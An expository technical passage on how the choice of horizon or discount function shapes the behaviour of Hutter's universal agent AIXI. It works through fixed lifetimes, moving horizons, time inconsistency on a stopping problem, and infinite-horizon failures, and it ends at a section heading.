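# Horizons, discount functions and time consistency in universal agents

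## The universal agent and its unspecified horizon

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in a world it does not know. Hutter set it out in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which joins two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probability of every outcome. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives the agent a way to make predictions when it doesn't know those probabilities. AIXI is incomputable, so no one can run it, but researchers use it as an upper limit on machine intelligence and as a setting for proving theorems about agents in general.

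AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, but that total is undefined until someone specifies how far into the future to count. Hutter's formula has a parameter for the last step at which rewards count, but the rest of the theory does not determine its value. Two copies of AIXI with the same beliefs and the same reward signal can take opposite actions because they use different last steps.

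### The interaction cycle and the universal mixture

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The reward is a number, usually between 0 and 1. For an agent that plays chess over and over, an action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward is 1 at the end of a won game and 0 at every other step.

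The history, $ax_{<k} = a_1x_1 \ldots a_{k-1}x_{k-1}$, is everything that has happened before step $k$. A policy $\pi$ picks an action for every possible history. An environment gives a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Hutter's model uses the whole history as the state, so no state ever occurs twice. Most work on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, instead assumes that some compact present state contains all that matters about the past.

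The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is the reward that the policy can expect from the present step to the last step that counts, $m_k$:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(ax_{<k}) = \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_{m_k} \mid ax_{<k}\right]$$

AIμ is the agent that knows $\mu$ and always takes the action with the highest value. By construction, no policy earns more expected reward in $\mu$ over a lifetime with a fixed end. This makes AIμ a useful baseline, because any bad behaviour must come from what it maximises rather than from ignorance of the world.

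AIXI does not know $\mu$. In its place it uses $\xi$, a mixture of all computable environments $\nu$:

$$\xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the sum over all environments to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence, and the weights favouring short programs to Occam's preference for simpler theories.

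As percepts come in, environments that predicted them badly lose weight. Hutter proved that whenever $\mu$ is computable, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ along the history the agent actually experiences. A planner also has to compare the histories that other actions would have produced, and the proof does not cover those.

### Planning to a last step

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action in one line. (The manuscript became a book chapter four years later, and some later papers cite it as Hutter (2007).) In the notation used above, the line is:

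$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_{m_k}} \sum_{x_{m_k}} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_{m_k}\right)\, \xi(x_{k:m_k} \mid ax_{<k},\, a_{k:m_k})$$

This formula is called expectimax because it alternates between an expectation over percepts and a maximum over actions. The horizon function gives $m_k$ for each $k$, and the horizon length $h_k = m_k - k + 1$ is the number of rewards in the sum. Replacing $\xi$ by $\mu$ gives AIμ.

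A two-step example illustrates this. The class contains only two deterministic environments, whose shortest programs are 10 and 11 bits long. Their weights, $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-11}$, normalise to 2/3 and 1/3. At step 1 the agent can cash in or look. Cashing in gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and 0.2 at step 2, whatever the agent does then. Looking gives no immediate reward but turns on a light, which is red in the first environment and blue in the second. At step 2 the agent goes left or right. After looking, going left gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and going right gives the reverse.

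Set $m_1 = 2$ and work backwards from the last step. After a red light only the first environment remains, and the best action, left, pays 1. After a blue light, right pays 1. Now average over the percepts at step 1:

- Cashing in is worth $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$.
- Looking is worth $0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1 = 1$.

The agent therefore looks. The formula takes the maximum over the second action inside the sum over the first percept, so it accounts for the agent choosing its second action after seeing that percept. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would cash in instead, because after looking it could do no better than go left regardless of what it saw, for an expected value of 2/3.

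With $m_1 = 1$ only the first reward counts, so the agent cashes in, because that gives 0.5 and looking gives 0. If a third step gives a reward of 1 after cashing in and 0 after looking, then with $m_1 = 3$ the totals are 1.7 for cashing in and 1 for looking, and the agent cashes in again. The beliefs and rewards are the same in all three cases, but the agent switches from cashing in to looking when $m_1$ goes from 1 to 2, and back when it goes from 2 to 3.

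*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines a measure of machine intelligence on the same model, observes that for every finite horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

The agent also redoes the whole calculation at every step, with a new $m_k$ if the horizon function says so, and the new plan can differ from the old one. (Discounting under which this never happens, whatever the environment, is time-consistent.)

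### Why the last step cannot simply go

Removing the last step and summing all future rewards does not solve the problem, because very different policies can then have the same infinite total. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and compare a policy that earns 1 at every step with one that earns 1 only at every thousandth step. After a million steps the first has earned a million and the second a thousand, but both totals grow without limit, so the maximum in the formula does not favour either policy. A policy that earns nothing for its first billion steps and then starts to earn steadily also has an infinite total. In a world where steady reward stays within reach, the undiscounted sum gives the highest possible value to almost any policy that keeps collecting some reward now and then for ever.

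Hutter recognized from the start that the limit of the reward sums might not exist as the lifetime $m$ goes to infinity. This, rather than computability, is the main reason he gives for restricting $m to a finite number in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He also defines a limit of the chosen actions instead of the sums, but the resulting agent can behave absurdly.

### Hutter's statement of the problem

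Hutter opens the passage on the horizon in his April 2000 paper by calling the horizon function the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model, a sentence that remains in the 2007 version. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a short account from December 2000, Hutter (2000) adds that ideally he would set $m$ to infinity, but that several subtleties prevent it.

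The abstract of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a "parameter-free" theory of artificial intelligence, but the body of the text says that the formula determines the agent uniquely except for the horizon $m_k$ and unimportant details. The ranking that places AIXI highest also depends on $m_k$. Hutter calls one policy at least as intelligent as another if, after every history, it has at least as high an expected reward under $\xi$ up to step $m_k$. Changing the horizon function changes the ranking, so each horizon function has its own most intelligent agent.

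Hutter counts the choice of universal computer used to measure program length as unimportant. Changing the computer shifts every $K$ by at most a constant, but the choice may matter more than he allows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, allows that it may be more than a theoretical nuisance in practice. The horizon is clearly a significant arbitrary choice, then, but it may not be the only one.

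In all three texts Hutter says he is not sure how much the choice matters. It may be of "marginal importance", provided that $m_k$ is large and simple to describe. His example is $2^{2^{16}}$, which has nearly twenty thousand digits but a very short definition. Or the choice may turn out to be a "central topic" for AIXI, and even for planning in any AI system.

His own results give some support to the first answer. In sequence prediction, where the agent's guess at the next symbol does not affect the sequence, AIμ makes the same guess for every $m_k$, so looking one step ahead is already optimal. If the agent's life divides into independent episodes of at most $l$ steps, and the horizon is at least $l$ steps long, AIμ's choice again does not depend on $m_k$, because its current action cannot affect later episodes. A chess player with $h_k = 1$ cannot play well, since nearly all moves bring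 no immediate reward, but once the horizon is well over the length of a game, extending it further does not improve play.

AIXI, however, is meant to handle every computable environment, and most of these do not come in episodes of known length. Someone has to choose the horizon function before the agent has learnt what its environment is like. The two papers from 2000 also raise a difficulty about very long horizons. Hutter had shown that $\xi$ approximates $\mu$ well over the planning window only when the agent's experience is much longer than the window. This condition does not hold for a fixed, distant $m$, and it can never hold for an infinite one. He replies that such distant rewards may act like random noise, with less and less influence on the present choice. He proves this for independent episodes. For the general case, he conjectures that an infinite horizon gives correct behaviour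 in "weakly separable" environments, his loose term for those whose distant parts have limited bearing on one another.

By 2003 he preferred one of the alternatives, a "universal" discount that the first paper did not include. Yet he left the closing paragraph almost unchanged, still in doubt between the same two possibilities.

### The choice as an input to the theory

Later work mostly replaces the sharp cut-off with a set of weights. The agent deciding at step $k$ multiplies the reward at step $t$ by a discount weight $d_t^k$ and maximises the weighted sum. The cut-off is then a special case, with weight 1 up to the last step and 0 afterwards. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) fixes a discount function $\gamma_t \geq 0$ with a finite infinite sum before it defines the agent, and uses the same function for finite lifetimes and infinite discounted ones. If rewards are bounded, the total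 is then finite, so policies no longer tie with infinite total reward. The paper requires little else of $\gamma$ beyond a mild computability condition, so a very large number of functions qualify.

Other authors keep the original form. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) lists among AIXI's parameters a horizon function $m(k) \geq k$, with no further restriction. In 2024 a textbook followed, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, covering two decades of progress since Hutter's first book. Catt's thesis contains an adapted version of its opening chapter from before publication, and there too the discount function belongs to the description of the agent's task. The value is

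$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(ax_{<k}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\, \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \gamma_t r_t \,\Big|\, ax_{<k}\right], \qquad \Gamma_k = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \gamma_t$$

where the division by the tail sum $\Gamma_k$ keeps values on the same scale at every step. AIXI is the policy that maximises this quantity under $\xi$, for whatever $\gamma$ the user has supplied.

The thesis also treats another free choice in the theory, the set of numbers that can serve as rewards. This choice is fairly harmless, since Catt shows that a Bayesian agent with only two possible rewards can learn just as well as one with an arbitrary reward set. By contrast, the choice of horizon alone determined the agent's first action in the toy case above.

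Genewein and colleagues address this most plainly in their 2026 report. They say that updating beliefs by Bayes' rule and preferring simple environments both follow from first principles and are not arbitrary choices. But for tasks without a finite length, they write, the trade-off between near and late reward has no unique optimal solution, and someone has to choose a discounting scheme. They therefore list a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, along with the computability of the environment and the universal prior. In their account, AIXI is optimal in that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under that prior, so the guarantee holds relative to the chosen scheme.

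Most of the candidate discount functions come from Hutter's own discussions, but hyperbolic discounting does not. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested hyperbolic and power discounting in a runnable approximation of AIμ.

| Candidate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | $m_k = m$ at every step |
| Moving horizon | $m_k = k + H - 1$, so that the next $H$ rewards count |
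| Horizon proportional to age | $h_k = \beta k$ |
| Infinite horizon without discounting | $m_k \to \infty$ |
| Geometric discounting | $d_t^k = \gamma^t$, with $0 < \gamma < 1$ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $d_t^k = 1/(1 + \kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa > 0$ |
| Power discounting | $d_t^k = t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$ |
| Universal discounting | $d_t^k = 2^{-K(t)}$ |

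## Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

With the simplest horizon functions, an agent counts every reward in full up to some last step and ignores all later rewards. With a fixed lifetime, $m_k = m$, the last step is the same for every decision. An agent with $m = 10$ counts steps 1 to 10 when it decides at step 1, steps 4 to 10 when it decides at step 4, and only step 10 when it decides at step 10. With a moving horizon, $m_k = k + H - 1$, the last step is always $H - 1$ steps after the current step $k$. An agent with $H = 10$ also counts steps 1 to 10 at step 1, but at step 4 it counts steps 4 to 13. The two agents make the same first decision but may choose differently from step 2 onward.

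### What a fixed lifetime gets right

If the designer knows how long the agent will run, $m_k = m$ is the right choice. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says that this choice "maximizes correctly" the expected future reward.

The agent also keeps its plans. At step 1 it ranks policies by $r_1 + \cdots + r_m$. By step $k$ it has received the first $k-1$ rewards and cannot change them, so ranking policies by the remaining sum $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ gives the same order. Sequential decision theory needs this property whenever an agent plans many actions ahead, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts a fixed lifetime to ensure it.

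One of Hutter's examples shows such an agent planning well. Whenever the agent works for $s$ days in a row, it earns the next $s^2$ days off with pay. A day of work gives a reward of 0 and a paid day off gives 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, AIμ works for the first 10 days and rests for the other 100, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would earn only 72.

### The costs of a fixed lifetime

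Designers seldom know $m$. Hutter points out that how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how good its outputs are, so the lifetime is partly a result of the agent's behaviour. A wrong guess can lose the agent a lot of reward. Suppose an agent can stop once, at a step of its choice, and receives a reward of $n/(n+1)$ for stopping at step $n$. An agent with $m = 1000$ waits until step 1000 for a reward of about 0.999. It could have had 0.9 at step 9, but the sum does not penalise delay, so it waits another 991 steps to gain less than 0.1. If its owner switches it off at step 999, it receives nothing.

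Guessing $m$ too low causes a different problem, because all rewards after step $m$ have weight zero. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* remarks that the agent is "presumably" retired by then, but if it is still running, its goal gives it no reason to prefer one action over another.

Behaviour also changes as the end approaches, because the window shrinks with each step. In the earlier choice between cashing in and looking at the light, an agent with two steps left looks, but at its last step it cashes in because it has no time to use what it would learn. Exploration and investment both lose their value in this way. This behaviour is correct if the agent's life really ends at $m$, but it is a fault if $m$ was only chosen for convenience.

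Finally, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states that a fixed lifetime makes asymptotic analysis impossible. Researchers would like to know whether a learning agent eventually acts as well as one that knows its environment. Answering this requires letting $k$ grow without limit, but $k$ never exceeds $m$.

Theorists can let $m$ grow instead. Hutter proved a theorem about average reward in this setting in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). If some policy can approach the best average in every environment of a class without knowing which one it is in, then a Bayesian agent with a long enough lifetime also comes close to the best average. However, each lifetime defines a different agent, so the theorem does not show that any single agent improves with age. Hutter calls this a weakness and turns to discounting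 to remove it.

### A prior that makes every policy optimal

When AIXI has a finite lifetime, the choice of prior can also make every policy optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a universal prior exists for every finite lifetime $m$, and they call it the indifference prior.

AIXI weights environments by the length of their programs, which depends on the universal computer that runs them. Leike and Hutter design an awkward computer for the case where actions are 0 or 1. It reads the first $m$ bits of any program as a key and runs the rest on an ordinary universal computer. Before it passes on the agent's action at step $t$, it flips the action if bit $t$ of the key is 1.

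With $m = 1$, a program for an environment that gives reward 1 for action 1 and reward 0 for action 0 has two versions. The key 0 leaves these rewards unchanged, and the key 1 swaps them. Both versions have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the agent expects the same reward from either action.

For a general $m$, every environment comes in $2^m$ equally weighted versions, one for each key. The keys turn any sequence of $m$ actions the agent chooses into each possible sequence exactly once, so all sequences have the same expected reward when averaged over the keys. Learning doesn't help, because the bits of the key are independent. Even if the agent finds out from its percepts that the computer flipped its earlier actions, its next action is still equally likely to be flipped or not. AIXI's behaviour up to step $m$ therefore depends only on how it breaks ties, and nothing after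 step $m$ counts.

If the computer stays the same, lengthening the lifetime breaks the tie between policies. The key covers only $m$ actions, and later actions reach the environment unaltered. Once rewards after step $m$ count, those later actions make some policies better than others. The first $m$ actions remain irrelevant because the keys still scramble them. A new computer with a key as long as the new lifetime would restore the tie. An agent that cares about infinitely many steps cannot be made completely indifferent this way, because no finite key covers all its actions.

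Leike and Hutter's result means that it is impossible to prove that a finite-lifetime AIXI behaves sensibly under every universal prior. It does not predict how AIXI would behave with a reasonable computer. They admit that theirs is unnatural, since it has no program of length $m$ or less.

They prove a companion result that is in some ways worse. For any policy and any finite lifetime, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones for as long as the agent has followed it. This prior gives great weight to a world that gives no more reward once the agent departs from the policy. An infinite lifetime only partly solves this problem. For any computable policy, there is a similar prior under which an AIXI that discounts over an infinite future gets almost exactly as much reward as that policy would. An infinite lifetime therefore removes the problem of the indifference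 prior but not the dependence on the choice of computer.

### The staircase

A moving horizon avoids several of these problems. The designer doesn't need to know when the agent will stop, the window never shrinks, and $k$ can grow without limit. But the agent may no longer carry out the plans it made earlier.

The standard example is the stopping problem described above, without a last step. At each step the agent can stop or wait. Waiting gives no reward. Stopping at step $n$ gives a reward of $n/(n+1)$ and nothing afterwards, so the available rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, used a version that starts with a reward of 0, and Lattimore and Hutter drew it in the form used here.

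Let $H = 2$, so that the agent counts the present reward and the next one.

1. At step 1 it can stop for 1/2, or wait and stop at step 2 for 2/3. It waits, and plans to stop at step 2.
2. At step 2 its window covers steps 2 and 3. Stopping now pays 2/3 as planned, but stopping at step 3 pays 3/4. It waits again.
3. At step $k$ it compares $k/(k+1)$ with $(k+1)/(k+2)$. The second is always larger, so it always waits.

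The agent earns nothing, although at every step it plans to collect a reward at the next one. By step 99 it is turning down a reward of 0.99 to gain about 0.0001 more. It knows the environment perfectly, so the failure comes from what it maximises.

A longer window doesn't help, because for any $H \geq 2$ the best plan at step $k$ is to stop at the last step in the window, and the window moves on before the agent gets there. With $H = 1$, the agent considers only the present reward, so it stops at once and gets 1/2. This is more than an agent with any longer moving horizon gets on the staircase.

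Compare an agent with geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$, which multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $0.9^t$:

| Step $n$ | Reward for stopping | Reward for stopping one step later | Discounted value, $0.9^n \cdot n/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 0.492 |

The largest value in the last column is at step 3. At step 1 the agent plans to stop there, still prefers this at steps 2 and 3, and collects 3/4. In general, it moves from step $n$ to step $n+1$ only if $\gamma > 1 - 1/(n+1)^2$. A more patient agent continues longer but still stops. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it stops at step 31 and collects 31/32.

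The moving horizon fails because the agent changes how much it values rewards on particular dates relative to each other. At step 1 the reward at step 3 has weight 0, but at step 2 it has the same weight as the reward at step 2. Under geometric discounting, the reward at step 3 is always worth 0.9 times as much as an equal reward at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if the relative weights of rewards on future dates never change.

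The same fault occurs in finance. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) uses a simple investment problem to show that decisions with a moving horizon are not time-consistent in general.

An obvious fix is to make the agent anticipate its own later decisions. Without this fix, it wrongly assumes that tomorrow's decision will use the same last step as today's. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* therefore attributes time inconsistency to bad planning. But the finance paper argues that the fix would eliminate the moving horizon. To consider tomorrow's action, the agent has to consider tomorrow's horizon, which is one day later, so it might as well adopt that horizon today. Repeating the argument pushes the horizon into the distant future.

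The argument does not justify its step from predicting a later self's preferences to sharing them. An agent can predict that its later self will count the reward at step 3 without counting that reward now. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent by treating its successive selves as players in a game.

### Why chess programs seldom have this problem

Many game-playing programs use a moving horizon. They search a fixed number of moves ahead, choose a move, and search to the same depth again on the next turn. If the staircase were typical of games, these programs would play terribly. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, and suggest that most strategic games do not have rewards arranged like the staircase. They presume this rather than demonstrate it, but the presumption is reasonable for chess.

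The staircase needs a reward that keeps improving for as long as the agent waits. In chess, a win on move 60 is worth the same as a win on move 40, so a player who can force mate gains nothing by delaying it. A program that scores all forced wins equally could still keep putting off mate, but a small deduction for each move of delay prevents this.

Chess games also end, so once the search reaches the end of the game, moving the window forward adds no new rewards and the agent keeps its old plan. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter analyzes strategic games with a maximum number of moves. Against a perfect opponent, AIμ then plays the minimax strategy (the best play against a best reply) for any horizon function whose window is at least as long as a game.

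Practical searches are usually much shorter than that. They use a heuristic reward at the cut-off, which Hutter mentions in his 2006 paper and which the plain moving horizon lacks. The program estimates the value of each final position in its search, and this estimate stands in for everything that happens later. If the estimate were exact, a shallow search would choose as well as a full one. When the estimate is poor, limited depth still causes mistakes, but they come from misjudging the position, not from a change in the program's goal.

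### Windows that grow

Any constant $H$ is too short for some task, so one option is to lengthen the window as the agent gains experience. Hutter considers $h_k = \beta k$, a window proportional to the agent's age. This avoids fixing a time scale in advance, and he thinks it resembles human planning, with $\beta$ around 1, because people aged $k$ years seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. He is still uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the very beginning.

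A slowly growing horizon may also suit a learning agent. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that the universal mixture's predictions converge to the truth even over an unbounded horizon, but convergence can be slow. The paper conjectures that convergence is reasonably fast when the horizon grows slowly, but offers no proof.

None of this stops the agent from abandoning its plans. In the staircase example, an agent waits forever under any horizon function that always reaches at least one step past the present, such as $h_k = 2k$. With power discounting weights $t^{-2}$, it stops at step 1 and takes 1/2, although Hutter says that a window proportional to age behaves qualitatively like power discounting.

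In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Hutter also warns that a fast-growing horizon such as $m_k = k^2$ can lead to "very poor performance", and refers to the discussion of horizons in his April 2000 paper. That discussion contains no calculation for $k^2$. Its bad case is a worker who earns $s^2$ days off for $s$ days of work, with a lifetime that goes to infinity. A short calculation shows that the quadratic horizon fails in the same environment.

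Suppose the agent has worked on every day before day $k$. Its window is the $k^2 - k + 1$ days from day $k$ to day $k^2$.

- If it works today, it will have $k$ days of work behind it and $k^2$ paid days off to come. It can rest on every remaining day in the window, for a total of $k^2 - k$.
- If it rests today, it has only $(k-1)^2$ paid days off, and these run out $k$ days before the window ends. From $k = 3$ on, at least two of those last $k$ days go unpaid, because a single day of work earns only a single day off. The total is at most $k^2 - k - 1$.

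On day 10, for instance, working gives 90 and resting gives 88. The options tie on days 1 and 2, and if the agent breaks those ties by working, it works forever and earns nothing. If it had instead repeatedly worked for two days and rested for four, its average reward would have been 2/3. AIXI doesn't know the rule at first, but Hutter expects it to discover the rule after some trial and error and then behave as AIμ does.

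Windows that grow more slowly avoid this particular trap. After $k-1$ days of work, the agent can rest at once and receive reward on each of the next $(k-1)^2$ days. No plan beats that if the window is at most $(k-1)^2$ days long. An agent whose window is constant or proportional to its age therefore eventually takes a first rest. With $h_k = 2k$, it does so by day 4.

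## Infinite horizons without discounting

With any finite horizon, the agent ignores some of the reward it could collect. Letting the last step go to infinity would include all of it, but the reward sums may then have no limit. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter therefore takes a limit of the agent's actions instead of its rewards.

### A limit of actions

Take the history before step $k$ as given, and let $a_k^{(m)}$ be the best action if the last step is $m$. For each $m$, collect the actions that are best for some last step at $m$ or later, and then keep the actions that appear in all of these sets:

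$$A_k^{(m)} = \{a_k^{(m')} : m' \geq m\}, \qquad A_k^{(\infty)} = \bigcap_{m \geq k} A_k^{(m)}$$

The infinite-horizon agent may take any action in $A_k^{(\infty)}$. Such an action is best for arbitrarily distant last steps, though not necessarily for all of them.

If the agent has finitely many actions, $A_1^{(\infty)}$ contains at least one of them, because there are infinitely many possible lifetimes and so some action must be best for infinitely many of them. With infinitely many actions, the set can be empty. Suppose the agent's first action is to name a positive integer $n$, and its only reward is $n/(n+1)$ at step $n$. The best number for a lifetime of $m$ steps is $m$, so each number is best for only one lifetime and $A_1^{(\infty)}$ is empty.

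The set can also contain several actions. Suppose the agent's first action commits it to one of two jobs. Job A pays 1 at step 1, job B pays 1 at each of steps 2 and 3, A pays at steps 4 to 7, B at steps 8 to 15, and so on, with each run of pay twice as long as the one before. In total pay, A leads 1 to 0 after step 1, B leads 2 to 1 after step 3, A leads 5 to 2 after step 7, and B leads 10 to 5 after step 15. The lead keeps alternating, so each job is best for arbitrarily large $m$, and the rule permits either. Hutter suggests taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order.

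This gives an agent with no horizon parameter, which Hutter calls "mathematically elegant". But the construction guarantees only that the agent has an action to take, not that its actions yield any reward.

### Immortal agents are lazy

Hutter's counterexample is the worker described earlier, who earns $s^2$ paid days off for every $s$ consecutive days of work. Two separate stretches of 5 days earn only 50 days off, while one stretch of 10 earns 100. With a lifetime of $m$ days, it is therefore best to do all the work at the start and rest until the end, so that $s + s^2 = m$. Solving for $s$ gives

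$$s = \sqrt{m + \tfrac{1}{4}} - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{reward} = s^2 = m + \tfrac{1}{2} - \sqrt{m + \tfrac{1}{4}}$$

| Lifetime $m$ | Days of work $s$ | Reward $s^2$ | Reward from repeating 2 days on, 4 days off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 72 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 6,732 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 667,332 |

Each of these plans is excellent, and they get better as $m$ grows. The share of life spent at work falls from about 9% to 1% to 0.1%. But the holiday also starts later, on day 11, then day 101, then day 1,001.

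If the agent has worked every day before day $k \geq 3$, working on day $k$ is strictly better than resting for every lifetime of at least $k^2 + k$ days. On day 11, for example, the agent with $m = 110$ starts its holiday, but an agent with a lifetime of 132 days or more keeps working. Rest can be optimal for only finitely many lifetimes, so $A_k^{(\infty)}$ contains only work. On the first two days, work and rest tie for some lifetimes, but Hutter codes work as 0 and rest as 1, so his fixed order picks work. The infinite-horizon agent therefore works every day for ever, and its total reward is 0. Hutter called this "obviously the worst possible behaviour" when he introduced the example in April 2000.

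The agent in this calculation is AIμ, which knows the rule about holidays from the start, so more learning would not help. Hutter expected AIXI to end up acting like AIμ in this environment, so he wrote in 2000 that AIXI fails here too. By 2003 he had weakened the claim to "(probably) fails".

The example also shows that an agent can behave very differently with an infinite lifetime than with an extremely long one. An agent that lives for $10^{12} + 10^6$ days works for a million days and then rests for a trillion, but an agent that lives forever never rests.

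### The missing optimum

The cause is easiest to see in a simpler problem, the staircase on which moving horizons failed. The agent can stop once, and stopping at step $n$ gives a reward of $n/(n+1)$. With a lifetime of $m$, the agent stops at step $m$, and its reward approaches 1 as $m$ grows. Without a finite lifetime, stopping one step later would always give more reward, so there is no optimal policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* defines the optimal value as the supremum over all policies and requires an optimal policy to attain it after every history. Here the supremum is 1, and no policy attains it. Hutter used a version of this problem in 2006 to make the same point about immortal agents.

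The policy for lifetime $m$ waits for $m - 1$ steps and then stops. As $m$ grows, these policies agree with "always wait" for longer and longer, so "always wait" is their limit. Their values approach 1, but "always wait" has value 0, so undiscounted reward is not a continuous function of the policy.

Discounting with a finite tail sum prevents this jump. A bound in Leike and Hutter implies that if two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, their values differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Without discounting, two policies can agree for a billion steps and their values can still differ by almost the whole available reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove more generally that an agent maximising a utility function over whole histories has an optimal policy whenever the utility is continuous.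 Continuity means roughly that sufficiently late events can change the utility only slightly. They note that optimal policies are "commonly undefined" for goals that depend only on the infinite tail of the history.

On the staircase no rule could have found an optimal policy, but the worker does have good policies for an infinite life. Repeatedly working two days and resting four gives an infinite total and an average of 2/3. It is better still to lengthen the cycle each time, by working 1 day and resting 1, then working 2 and resting 4, then working 3 and resting 9, and so on. After ten rounds this agent has rested on 385 of 440 days, and its average reward approaches 1. The worker fails because of the particular rule that Hutter tried, which takes the limit of the best plans for finite lifetimes. Each of those plans has a single stretch of work, and among plans of that kind a longer stretch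 is always better.

An agent with a moving horizon also waits forever on the staircase, but because its preferences change as its window moves. If the window is two steps long, forcing the agent to keep its first plan would earn it a reward of 2/3. The infinite-horizon agent gives every date the same weight at every step, so its preferences never change. Forcing it to keep its first plan would achieve nothing, because it has no best date to stop.

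The procrastination paradox, which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, resembles both failures but concerns an agent's trust in proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone, its next self will either press it or have a proof that a later self will, so the button will get pressed either way. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Unlike the staircase, this problem has an optimal action at every step, because pressing the button achieves the goal completely. The agent goes wrong by assuming that whatever its successors prove is true. If it reasons in ordinary set theory, which cannot establish its own soundness, it cannot justify waiting, so it presses the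 button. However, it also cannot justify some obviously safe changes to its own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound.

### Averages and differential gain

One possible fix is to maximise the long-run average reward, the limit of $(r_k + \cdots + r_m)/(m - k + 1)$ as $m$ goes to infinity. This average can't exceed the largest single reward, so infinite totals are no longer a problem. But Hutter points out that a finite number of rewards has no effect on an infinite average. An agent can do anything for its first billion steps, behave optimally afterwards, and score the same as an agent that behaved optimally from the start. It can also waste a second billion steps without lowering its score, as long as it behaves optimally after that. The worker can still reach an average of 1 after any finite number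 of days of work, so working one more day never lowers the average the worker can reach, yet working every day gives an average of 0. On the staircase the criterion is useless, because a single reward averages out to 0 no matter when the agent collects it.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on agents in very general environments, similarly criticizes the limit average and adds that requiring the limit to exist severely restricts the environments. Job A above fails this requirement. Its average is 1/3 at the end of every unpaid run and close to 2/3 at the end of every later paid run, so it never converges.

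The differential gain, also called the relative gain, adds up the amounts by which each reward exceeds or falls short of a benchmark, usually the long-run average. This makes it sensitive to early waste. If one agent earns 1 at every step and another earns nothing until step 1,001 and 1 per step from then on, their averages are equal but their differential gains differ by 1,000. The gain is well defined in environments with a compact state where every policy eventually circulates through the same set of states. In the wider class that AIXI has to handle, it can be infinite. Hutter accepts this because infinite gains can still be ranked against finite ones, but he objects that the sum may oscillate and have no limit, which he calls "the old convergence problem in slightly different form". Against a benchmark of 1/2 per step, for example, job A is ahead by 0.5 after step 1, behind by 0.5 after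 step 3, ahead by 1.5 after step 7 and behind by 2.5 after step 15, and the swings keep growing.

There may be no best policy even when the gain exists. On the staircase, stopping at step $n$ gains $n/(n+1)$ over never stopping, which has no maximum because it keeps increasing with $n$.

### Settling for nearly the best

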